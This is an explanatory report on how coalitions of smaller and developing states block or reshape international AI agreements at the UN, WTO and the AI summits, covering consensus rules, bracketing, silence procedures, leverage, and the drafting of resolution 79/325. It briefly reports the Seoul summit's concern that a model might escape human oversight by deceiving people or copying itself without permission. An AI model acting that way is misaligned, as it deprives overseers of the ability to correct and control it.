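# How coalitions of smaller and developing states block or reshape international AI agreements

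## How states block or reshape an international agreement

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are agreements between governments about what states, and through them companies and armed forces, may do with the technology. They range from treaties that bind the states that ratify them to non-binding summit declarations. A frontier state is one whose companies train the most capable AI systems, and in 2026 only the United States and China qualify. All other countries, most of them small or developing, are non-frontier states, and together they hold nearly all the seats in the bodies where diplomats negotiate. They can use those seats to block, which means keeping a forum from adopting a text, a mandate or an agenda item, or to reshape, which means changing a text's content, its priorities or who must do what before letting it pass.

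Ministers and career diplomats negotiate international AI agreements, often with companies, researchers and campaign groups in the room. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, followed these talks until mid-2025 and found that governments had put AI on the agenda of existing organisations, such as the United Nations (UN), and had also set up new forums for AI alone, such as the AI summits. He concludes that in both, states still decide the agenda, the final text and how to carry it out. Their agreements are mostly soft law, meaning written commitments that are not legally binding. Only a few states take part continuously in the most important of these efforts.

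### Decision rules

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, "important questions", such as recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and other questions need a simple majority. No state has a veto, but the Assembly can only make recommendations, except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs. Security Council decisions bind every UN member. On matters of substance, they need nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The two frontier AI states, China and the United States, can therefore each veto any binding Council decision on AI. Seven of the ten elected members could also block one by withholding their votes.

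Many other forums decide by consensus, which means a decision passes unless a participating state formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO) defines this rule most precisely, counting only objections from members present at the meeting. This requires less than unanimity, because silent and absent members are treated as consenting. A government that cannot afford to send a delegate therefore cannot block decisions made at that meeting.

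| Forum | Decision rule | Legal force | Who can stop a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions | Recommendation only, except on the UN's budget and internal affairs | Half of those voting, or just over a third on important questions |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Consensus | New protocols bind the states that ratify them; reports of expert groups bind nobody | Any one party to the convention |
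| WTO | Consensus, with voting as a fallback that members almost never use | Binding on members; some agreements bind only those that join | Any one member present |
| AI summits | No fixed rule; the host drafts a declaration and each state decides whether to endorse it | Political commitment only | Nobody can stop the others from endorsing, though the host can drop or rewrite a text |
| UN Security Council | Nine of fifteen votes and no permanent member against | Decisions bind all UN members | Any one permanent member, or seven members together |

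Several of these forums habitually rely on consensus more than their rules require. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, observes that UN disarmament talks have traditionally sought consensus whatever the formal rule. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and landmines. According to the United Nations record of the convention's 2006 review conference, the parties had until then taken no decision by vote. For the current expert group on autonomous weapons, however, consensus is mandatory. Its mandate, reprinted in a report on the convention's annual meeting (United Nations, 2025), requires it to work and to adopt its report by consensus.

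WTO members may vote when consensus fails, but *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) reports that they have done so only a few times in thirty years, including to admit Ecuador. Members can add a plurilateral agreement, which binds only those that join it, to the WTO's rulebook "exclusively by consensus", with no option to vote. A state can therefore keep such an agreement out of the rulebook even if it would have no obligations under it.

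WTO members have long disagreed about whether the consensus rule protects states or invites abuse. The African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) Group call the rule non-negotiable because it shields the smallest and poorest members from the power of the largest. The European Union accepts that a member may refuse a text over a key national interest, but complains that members also obstruct texts that would place no burden on them. Van den Bossche, a former chair of the WTO's appeals court, grants that consensus makes decisions more legitimate and compliance more likely, but thinks its abuse has largely paralysed the organisation. His criticism extends beyond small states. In April 2025 the United States blocked, for the 86th time, a proposal to start appointing judges to the appeals court, which Colombia had tabled on behalf of 130 members.

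Any WTO member can block an amendment that would loosen the consensus rule. Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, examined the legal route each reform proposal would need and found that an amendment to the consensus article takes effect only when every member has accepted it. The same is true of the article on adding plurilateral agreements. A three-quarters majority can issue a binding interpretation of the WTO's rules, but it cannot use that power to bypass the amendment procedure.

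Outside the Security Council, a majority can adopt a treaty text over the objections of a few states, but it cannot bind a state that declines to ratify. Losing a vote in the General Assembly therefore embarrasses a frontier state more than it constrains it.

Political scientists use the term "veto player" for an actor whose agreement is needed for a change. In George Tsebelis's theory of law-making, the difficulty of change depends on how far apart the veto players' preferences are, so adding one that wants what the others already want makes no difference. By that reasoning, agreement at the WTO is easier to reach than its 166 legal vetoes suggest, because many of them belong to governments with similar interests.

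Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) gives a harsher reason for discounting the number. It examines how consensus worked in the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Bargaining by the rules produced outcomes that benefited the parties roughly equally, while bargaining by power, in which governments used leverage from outside the rules such as the size of their markets, produced lopsided outcomes that could leave some members worse off. In his evidence, trade rounds opened with rule-based bargaining and closed with power-based bargaining, and the binding law was made at the end. The European Community and the United States dominated the agenda throughout. Steinberg uses the term "organized hypocrisy" for this combination of formal equality among states and a very unequal distribution of power.

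### Standing blocs and single-issue coalitions

Rolland's *Developing Country Coalitions at the WTO* (2007) points out that developing countries make up about three-quarters of the WTO's members, yet many of them have little or no voice unless they ally with others. The bargaining literature defines a coalition narrowly. Patel's *New Faces in the Green Room* (2007), following the political scientist John Odell, defines it as a set of governments that openly coordinate to defend one position in a negotiation, which excludes groups of countries that meet only to look for compromises.

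Narlikar's *International Trade and Developing Countries* (2003) provides the usual way of classifying coalitions, a spectrum from blocs to single-issue coalitions. Members of a bloc share an identity or outlook and try to take a common position on every subject over many years. States join a single-issue coalition to secure a specific gain or oppose a specific threat, and they leave when the matter is over.

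The largest standing bloc is the Group of 77, or G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN. Seventy-seven governments founded it in 1964 at the first UN Conference on Trade and Development, and for two decades it conducted most of the developing world's joint diplomacy. It now has more than 130 members, including oil exporters and low-lying islands. On many subjects it speaks jointly with China, as "G77 and China". In AI negotiations, this means that the group that speaks for most non-frontier states also speaks for China, one of the two frontier states.

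*Bargaining Together in Cancun* (Narlikar and Tussie, 2003) identifies two chronic weaknesses of developing-country coalitions: they carry little economic weight, and they break apart. They break apart because of how they hold together. To keep every member on board, a bloc adds each one's favourite demand to a common list, and it then cannot drop any demand without betraying a member. An opponent who will not accept the whole list can instead offer one or two members what they most want. Once one member leaves, the others follow because they fear being the last to hold out.

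Single-issue coalitions are more flexible, and for a time in the 1980s they seemed promising. Before the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the WTO, a hard-line bloc of ten developing countries (the G10) refused to let services such as banking onto the agenda. A mixed group of developing and smaller rich states, led by Colombia and Switzerland, studied the question and drafted a text that became the basis of the round's opening declaration. But few later coalitions of this kind lasted. Governments joined several at once and had conflicting loyalties, or moved to another when a more pressing subject came up.

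Narlikar and Tussie examined most closely the WTO's ministerial conference at Cancún in September 2003, where a coalition on agriculture, the G22, combined the two types. Brazil, China and India led the coalition, which included food exporters that wanted open markets and countries with millions of smallholders who feared them. It held together, though observers had expected it to collapse before the conference ended. Its leaders had settled their differences in advance with a formula that suited both camps, and they supported the demands of related coalitions and based their proposals on serious research. The conference then failed over other subjects, including investment and competition policy. Botswana, on behalf of the African Union, refused any deal that contained even one of the four disputed topics, South Korea refused any deal without all four, and the chair ended the talks.

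Narlikar and Tussie do not call this an outright success, because the coalitions stayed united and blocked the agreement but won none of their demands. They attribute that failure partly to the G22's strategy of asking for a great deal and offering almost nothing in exchange.

### The tactics

The simplest tactic is *withholding consensus*, in which a delegate formally objects before the chair declares the decision taken. The objection need not concern the substance of the decision. The United States once refused to adopt the agenda of a WTO meeting, which prevented the creation of a dispute panel that Venezuela had requested. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) describes states in the weapons convention that prevented substantial debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure.

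Under a *silence procedure*, the chair circulates a text with a deadline, and the text is adopted unless a government objects in writing before then. A government that objects *breaks silence*, which reopens the text for negotiation.

*Bracketing* means putting square brackets around words that a delegation does not accept. The words stay in the draft, but the forum cannot adopt the draft by consensus until someone removes the brackets, so each pair gives the delegation some leverage over the final agreement. Negotiators also bracket figures they have not settled, as the G22 did with its deadlines for ending export subsidies.

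States use *issue linkage* when they withhold consent on one issue unless they get concessions on another. Before the Uruguay Round, the G10 threatened to block any new round until governments had dealt with earlier promises to freeze and dismantle trade barriers.

*Using the chair* relies on the presiding officer's powers, which usually include writing the compromise draft, inviting delegations to small meetings and judging when to call for a decision. At the WTO these small meetings are called the green room, and a handful of countries used to strike bargains there before showing them to everyone else. Patel found that coalitions had changed this by sending a coordinator to speak for the group and report back, so that developing countries were represented in meetings that had previously admitted only a few of them. The post of chair can also be a burden. The Eastern European states gave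 up their turn to nominate a president for the weapons convention's review conference in November 2026, which left the task to the Non-Aligned Movement, another large grouping of mostly developing states.

Where the rules allow it, states can *force a vote*. A majority can do this to adopt a text over an objection. A single objector can also do it, so that the text can't be presented as having everyone's agreement.

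*Forum shifting* means moving a negotiation to a body with different members or a different decision rule. States blocked by a veto in Geneva can take the subject to the UN General Assembly, where they need only a majority. Powerful states can also move negotiations elsewhere. Under one American proposal in Naidu's survey, willing WTO members would conclude trade agreements outside the organization, which requires no other member's consent, and try to bring them into it later.

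### Leverage and credible threats

A state's legal power to block a text applies only inside one forum. How much other states will concede to avoid a block depends on the coalition's leverage and its outside option. Leverage is what the other states would lose if the coalition stayed out of the agreement. The outside option is what the coalition's members can do, and how well they fare, if the forum reaches no agreement. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), a paper about researchers and their employers, combines the two in a definition borrowed from labour economics. It defines bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side if the two sides fail to agree, and to avoid or absorb one's own losses.

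A coalition's threat to refuse a deal is credible only if the coalition would be at least as well off with no deal. The G22 was in that position at Cancún, in the view of its coordinator, the Brazilian minister Celso Amorim. He argued that the draft by the European Union and the United States would lock in their farm subsidies in return for very modest gains, and that developing countries would then wait another 15 or 18 years for a new round, with their bargaining chips already used up.

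Outside governments can also press members one at a time by changing what each stands to gain by accepting an agreement or lose by refusing it. The United States reportedly offered some Central American members of the G22 larger tariff quotas and threatened to slow down regional trade integration. Neither the offer nor the threat affected their legal right to object.

### An invented example

The first of two hypothetical agreements is a trade deal. It is worth 100 to the other parties if a coalition of developing states joins and 60 if it doesn't, so the coalition's leverage is 40. The others offer the coalition terms worth 6, but its outside option is worth 10, so its threat to refuse is credible. If the opening offer had been worth 15, the threat would have been a bluff. If every unit the coalition gains is a unit the others lose, the coalition needs at least 4 more to join, and the others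 can add up to 40 before they would do better without it, which leaves plenty of room for a bargain.

The figure of 60 applies only if the others can conclude the deal in another forum. If the forum works by consensus and there is no alternative to it, they lose the whole 100 when a state objects. The value of a legal veto therefore depends on how much the others would lose by going elsewhere, through delay, reduced legitimacy or fewer members.

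The second agreement, on AI safety, addresses a tail risk, meaning a catastrophic outcome of low or uncertain probability. Preventing it benefits all states, whether or not they contribute. The agreement cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.55 percentage points if every state joins, and by 0.50 if only the frontier states do. The coalition's leverage is the 0.05-point difference, one eleventh of the total benefit, compared with two-fifths in the trade deal. The coalition can still block the whole text in a forum that requires consensus, but the frontier states can then sign the same terms among themselves and get the 0.50-point reduction.

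Staying out is a credible threat because the coalition's members would still enjoy most of the protection without taking on any duties, but for the same reason it hardly hurts the other states. Blocking the text would hurt them if the frontier states had no other forum or were unwilling to use one, but the coalition's own populations would then lose the full 0.55 points of protection. A government would go through with blocking only if it thought the risk remote, found the terms too burdensome, or expected the frontier states to sign elsewhere anyway.

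Even 0.05 percentage points of annual risk amounts to 400,000 expected deaths a year if the catastrophe would kill 800 million people. Frontier states that took this estimate seriously would have good reason to offer the coalition something in return for signing. The coalition's leverage therefore depends partly on whether their governments believe the risk is real.

The coalition's leverage depends even more on the assumption, behind the figure of 0.50, that dangerous activity stays in the states that have signed. If companies instead responded to the agreement by moving their riskiest work to states outside it, the frontier states alone might achieve a cut of only 0.10 points, and the coalition's leverage would rise from 0.05 to 0.45. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that this possibility should be taken seriously. They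 start from a warning by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that a single loophole or weak link could undo AI governance everywhere, and list ways a country of the global south could become one. It might host the supercomputers or data centres used to train a highly capable system, or developers there might adapt a powerful, openly released model. Their leading examples are India and Singapore. A country with neither the data centres nor the developers gains little of this leverage unless it negotiates in a coalition with countries that have them.

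## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted the Global Digital Compact. In this non-binding agreement on digital technology, governments decided to create two bodies for AI. An Independent International Scientific Panel would assess the research on the technology, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance would bring governments together with companies, academics and campaign groups. The Compact left the size, membership and powers of both bodies open. According to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*, the Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the talks on these questions. They circulated a new draft at each stage, which shows when each concession was made.

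### The drafts up to June 2025

The first draft, from March 2025, would have split the panel into two tiers. According to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by the civil-society digital policy project CADE, the UN Secretary-General would have appointed twenty experts to run the work, and the Assembly would have elected forty advisers to contribute to it. Member states would therefore have chosen only the junior tier. The May draft proposed a single panel of forty, appointed by a separate committee of twenty. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), states would have elected half of that committee through the Plenary on AI, a new organ of the Assembly.

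The next version, which the UN (2025) published on 4 June, omitted both the committee and the Plenary. The Secretary-General would now recommend a closed list of forty people, and the Assembly would appoint them.

By mid-June the G77 and China had announced that they could not support this draft. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) summarises their position. It was published by Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation that lobbied throughout the talks and disagreed with the group on several points. The group wanted the new institutions to give priority to helping developing countries write their own AI policies, laws and regulations. It asked for capacity-building so that more countries would share in the benefits of AI. It also insisted on the primacy of member states in global AI governance, which in GPD's reading left other participants little room. GPD thought the June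 draft had already gone too far in that direction, because it gave governments more control over the panel's membership and cut everyone else's part in the Dialogue to a single plenary segment.

The group's 130-odd members make up about two-thirds of the UN, enough to defeat any resolution in the General Assembly or pass one over every objection, so withholding its support there comes close to blocking. The group could also have passed its own text, but it was asking the rich states for money and technology, and outvoting them would have been a poor way to get either.

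### What changed after the refusal

A third revision followed on 24 June, a week after GPD described the deadlock. The table compares the draft the group rejected, the draft that replaced it and the text the Assembly adopted as resolution 79/325.

| Clause | Draft of 4 June | Draft of 24 June | Resolution 79/325, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel size and regional balance | 40 members; geographic balance is one of several selection criteria | 40 members "with balanced geographic representation" | As on 24 June |
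| Choice of members | Secretary-General recommends a closed list, after considering nominations from states and others; Assembly appoints | List no longer "closed"; at most two members of one nationality; no UN staff | Candidates from countries at different technological levels also considered; at most two members of one nationality or affiliation |
| Military uses | Mentioned only as outside the Compact | Outside the focus of the resolution | Outside all activities of the panel and the Dialogue |
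| Status of the panel's reports | One a year, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Same | Same |
| Safety as a theme of the Dialogue | First of six themes | First of seven, same wording | As on 24 June |
| Capacity as a theme | "Capacity gaps", without detail | Access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills | As on 24 June |
| Later agreement on AI governance | A chapter in the planned review of the Compact | A separate General Assembly resolution | Consultations on "common understandings" |

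The group's clearest gain was on capacity. In the version that the UN (2025) released on 24 June, the drafters expanded the two words "capacity gaps" to about forty, covering help for developing countries with computing and skills. They also added a seventh theme, on open-source software, open data and open AI models, and a paragraph on how UN agencies could assist with capacity-building. They moved regional balance into the clause that founds the panel. The drafts don't show who requested each change, so the link to the group's refusal is circumstantial, but the changes closely match its demands and came within days.

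The group gained almost no funding. The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources". It encourages but does not require donors to pay for delegates from developing countries to travel. It also encourages UN agencies to offer tailored assistance within their existing budgets. The group had asked for institutions that put developing countries' needs first, but obtained a discussion topic and a request to existing agencies.

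States obtained more on the choice of members. The Assembly appoints all forty, and the Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominate. That phrase was removed in the fourth revision, dated 17 July, but restored in the final text. The July draft (UN, 2025) also replaced the limit of two members per nationality with a limit per affiliation, and the final resolution contains both. However, members serve in a personal capacity, not as government delegates, and must disclose conflicts of interest. Anyone can apply through an open call.

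Neither the military exclusion nor the limit on the panel's reports can safely be attributed to the G77. The Compact was already confined to non-military matters, and successive drafts only made the exclusion more explicit. GPD objected that the exclusion might put many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, outside the remit of both bodies. The limit on the reports comes from the word "non-prescriptive", which was already in the June draft when the G77 rejected that draft. It means that the panel may describe a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it.

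The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), placed the July draft under a silence procedure that gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The text adopted in August differs from that draft, so either a government objected or the two ambassadors reopened the draft themselves.

CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) identifies the change to the later agreement on AI governance as the most significant one made after July. In June the plan was for a General Assembly resolution, which proved contentious. In July this became a negotiated declaration, and in August it was reduced to consultations on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. CADE does not name the states that objected. The change disadvantages the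 G77, which could if necessary pass a resolution by majority vote, whereas common understandings also require the agreement of the governments it could have outvoted.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025.

### The G77 statement and the vote on the panel

When consultations on the Dialogue opened in New York on 13 January 2026, the G77 again raised what the resolution had left out. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) asked that discussions of AI governance come with "adequate financing, capacity-building, and technology transfer", chiefly from richer countries to poorer ones. Because China negotiates on the developing side, the demand for technology falls mainly on the United States and its allies. The group also wanted the Dialogue to have a "strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central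 to its outcomes, and wanted this to govern the meeting's format, location and participants. It welcomed a report by the Secretary-General on options for financing capacity-building, all of which were voluntary.

A month later the Assembly had to appoint the panel. UN agencies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended forty. On 12 February the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about seventy member states did not vote.

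The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (AP, 2026). She said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and preferred to work with like-minded nations. It also objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members. The panel's terms forbid it to prescribe anything, so the complaint about dictation makes more sense as an objection to what the UN might attempt next.

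Ukraine abstained because the list included a Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov. The Assembly voted on all forty names together, so Ukraine could not reject one and accept the rest. AP gives no reason for Paraguay's vote.

America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did China, the other frontier state. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that a vote had been called, according to the UN (2026). The United States could keep the panel's appointment from being unanimous but could not block it. Two American academics joined the panel despite their government's opposition, alongside two experts from China.

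Nearly half of the panel's members come from developing regions, according to the UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a diplomats' meeting held a week before the vote. That is below those regions' share of UN membership but far above their share of AI research. The summary puts Africa's share of AI research at about 2 percent.

### The Geneva session

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that 163 countries sent delegations and that more than 60 ministers came. Over 1,000 organisations from outside government also took part, and total attendance passed 3,000. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, describes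 the session as the first AI forum to seat all 193 UN members. All were entitled to attend, but CADE's figure implies that about thirty did not send a delegation.

The meeting produced no negotiated text. Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary, which governments do not have to approve. Coalitions therefore could not use the tactics that work on a draft resolution, such as bracketing a phrase or breaking silence. A coalition that wants to shape the outcome has to persuade the co-chairs or fill the speaking time. No government has committed itself to anything in the summary. CADE lists its recurring themes as closing the gaps between countries in AI, strengthening capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and international cooperation. The co-chairs also recorded calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and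 institutions, and for helping developing countries to build and govern AI as well as use it.

The United States sent a working-level official, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), by two researchers at the Indian institute Digital Futures Lab, refers to America's "absence" but also describes the country as outside or peripheral to the Dialogue. "Peripheral" is more accurate, since the United States did send an official. The European Union's representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

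Financing came up again when the South Centre (2026), a research organisation that developing countries run jointly, told the session that governments needed to fund their existing commitments and make measurable progress in carrying them out.

The panel presented its first report at the opening, less than five months after its appointment. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of Canada and the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines, in line with the rule that one must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel argued that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. It found that the length of software task AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. It also documented how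 heavily computing power is concentrated in the two frontier states, and attributed the divide between countries to unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as to unequal access. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they said these would politicise the panel's evidence.

### What governments ranked first

Over 1,500 written submissions came in during six months of consultations before the session. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

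A plausible explanation is that training programmes and computing time go to identifiable countries, whose ministries can announce them. A delegation that uses its influence to prevent a tail risk gives up these specific benefits for protection its country might get anyway. Campaign groups and academics don't face that choice, since few of them would administer the aid.

The ranking is weak evidence for this, however. It records only first choices, so safety may have come a close second among governments. It also puts rich and poor governments in one category, and most of the world's governments are poor or middle-income. The respondents were self-selected rather than sampled.

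The word "safety" is also a difficulty because it covers very different dangers. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five civil-society coalitions wrote after the session, classes intimate deepfakes made without consent and gendered disinformation as safety failures. It also calls for prohibitions or moratoria on AI systems that meaningfully enhance chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Someone who ranked safety first might have meant either kind of danger.

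Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society contributed the largest share. The safety-first groups should therefore not be dismissed as campaigners from rich countries either. Some of the disagreement may lie between governments in the global south and organisations in the same countries, but only a breakdown by both region and type of respondent could establish that.

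At the February meeting that the UN Foundation summarised, governments said they did not want to choose between innovation and safety, or between development and human rights. Capacity-building and safety also overlap in practice, because regulators need staff and computing power to test models for safety.

### Did the coalition dilute safety?

The case that it did starts with the G77 statement of January 2026, which contains neither "safety" nor "risk". In it, the group asks for "reliable" and "responsible" AI, but its concerns are infrastructure, skills and finance. In Geneva, the resolution's seven themes became four, and safety moved from first to third, behind the opportunities of AI and the divides between countries. Aneja and Gupta think this order reflects an assumption that more access to AI is desirable in itself, and that it neglects the question of who profits from the spread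 of a risky technology. CADE's list of the summary's recurring themes also doesn't include safety as a separate item, but the list comes from a short news report, which is weak evidence of what 3,000 people discussed over two days.

The drafts suggest the opposite. From 4 June to the final resolution, the safety theme stayed at the top of the list and kept its wording, "the development of safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The group's refusal came in the middle of that period and changed neither. CADE's summaries include safety among the Dialogue's tasks in the May draft but not in the March draft, so the subject became more prominent during the talks. The panel's mandate to assess "opportunities, risks and impacts" also stayed the same. In any case, such texts normally pair the promise of AI with its dangers. Natorski found the same balance in the declaration of the 2023 AI Safety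 Summit, which was about the dangers of the most capable systems.

Safety, like each of the other three themes, had its own plenary session in Geneva. The panel also gave safety prominence in its report, which was not about development alone even though almost half the members were appointed from developing regions. Some of the specialists who discussed the summer's meetings with Tanner and colleagues credited the report with extending the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. They also noted that biological risks were a concern in both this report and the separate International AI Safety Report.

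Open models, which anyone may download and adapt, became a theme of the Dialogue after the group's refusal. They appeal to countries without frontier companies of their own, but including this theme could reduce safety. Developers can't recall an open model once they have released it, so a dangerous capability would spread along with the useful ones. The resolution only provides for discussion of the subject, however.

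On this evidence, the coalition added its own priorities to the agenda without removing safety, though it may have reduced the speaking time safety received. The larger obstacles to any UN rule against catastrophic AI risks would have existed even if the G77 had cared only about safety. The panel cannot make recommendations, the Dialogue cannot make decisions, and neither may deal with military systems. Guterres called again for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech, but Aneja and Gupta found that the discussions largely left out the use of AI in war. The frontier state with most of the computing power also rejects the UN's role in governing AI altogether.

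### Divisions within the global south

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that G77 members have little reason to act as one on AI. It sorts countries by what they are able to do and what they want from AI governance. Ability covers infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions. The study treats ability as the main explanation because it limits which policies a government can realistically choose.

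| Type | What it mainly seeks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | AI that serves development goals | Most African Union members |
| Rule-balancing | Adapting outside rules on safety and compliance | ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Technological and regulatory independence | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| External-embedding | A place in existing regional and global frameworks | Pacific island states, Caribbean nations |

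Safety is a defining aim only for the rule-balancing states, while help with computing and skills is useful to all four types. The General Assembly had already devoted a resolution to such help in July 2024, before the Compact. A bloc that must keep every member's support would probably press for capacity-building and stay quiet about safety, as the G77 did in January. The typology can't prove that the G77 acted for this reason, but it offers a simpler explanation than hostility to safety rules.

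Cai and Guan doubt that the global south will become a "third pole" in AI governance soon, because its members differ too much in their needs, their technological dependence and the regulation they prefer. They expect looser, single-issue coalitions instead, on matters such as affordable computing, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. They consider the practical ability to evaluate models, regulate purchases and obtain computing power more important than representation in international forums. They wrote the study for a forum at China's state-organised AI conference, and its emphasis on supplying capability suits the Chinese government, which offers to supply it. The finding that the south is divided is less convenient for Beijing, which negotiates alongside the G77 as though the south were united.

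A vote in November 2026 gives some support to that finding. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, considered a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue, the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reported in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Russia presented the draft in terms that developing states often use. Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov told Russian media that AI should not be a monopoly of selected states or companies and that developing countries needed wider access, according to Алешин (2026) in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, a report on a state broadcaster's website.

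EconoTimes's *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union. Even if every vote in favour came from the G77, at least fifty of its members must have voted against, abstained or stayed away. Some may have objected to Russia's sponsorship rather than the text. The vote to appoint the panel nine months earlier was less divided, with 117 states in favour and two against. The draft still needs the full Assembly's approval.

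States will next bargain over content around the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold the consultations on common understandings. The Dialogue's mandate ends after that meeting unless the Assembly renews it in the review of the Compact.

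## The AI summits and the US and Chinese groupings

In November 2023 the British government brought 27 other countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI systems. South Korea, France and India have since hosted later summits in the series. No state has a veto at these meetings, yet in a little over two years the summits' main subject changed from catastrophic risk to the spread of AI through the world's economies.

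### The four declarations

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models, through misuse or loss of control. The United States and China endorsed the warning, as did Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The declaration has one sentence on capacity-building in developing countries.

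Six months later, in Seoul, ministers went further on both subjects. Their statement, reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), describes two severe risks. A model might help a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. A separate section on inclusivity covered training and joint research with developing countries. Ten heads of government, all from rich countries, signed a shorter declaration with the EU. Neither document lists China or Brazil among its supporters.

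About sixty countries, including China and India, endorsed the Paris statement of February 2025 on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that the Americans had raised concerns about the wording. The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the text but that the statement lacked enough "practical clarity on global governance" and contained too little on national security, according to *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Others objected that the statement was too weak on safety. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the statement because it was vague.

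In New Delhi a year later, governments agreed on a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". At Bletchley they had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of AI's "potential risks", while in Delhi they noted that a deeper understanding of its "potential security aspects" "remains important".

| Summit | Endorsed by | Notable absences | Catastrophic risk | Access and development |
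|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among those attending | The main subject | One sentence on capacity-building |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU; leaders of 10 and the EU | China, Brazil | Two severe risks described; thresholds planned | One of three sections in the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | United States, United Kingdom | None named | First among the stated priorities |
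| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | No public refusal by a frontier state | None named; about 100 words on "secure and trusted" AI | Most of the text |

The Delhi figures come from the copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) from the Embassy of India in Belgrade. Nigeria and Türkiye, which had endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul, are not among the signatories it lists, but governments could add their names later. The South Centre counted 92 signatories by March.

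Only the first and last of these texts were endorsed by both the United States and China. China did not endorse the Seoul statement, which has the most detailed account of catastrophic risk.

### What a host controls

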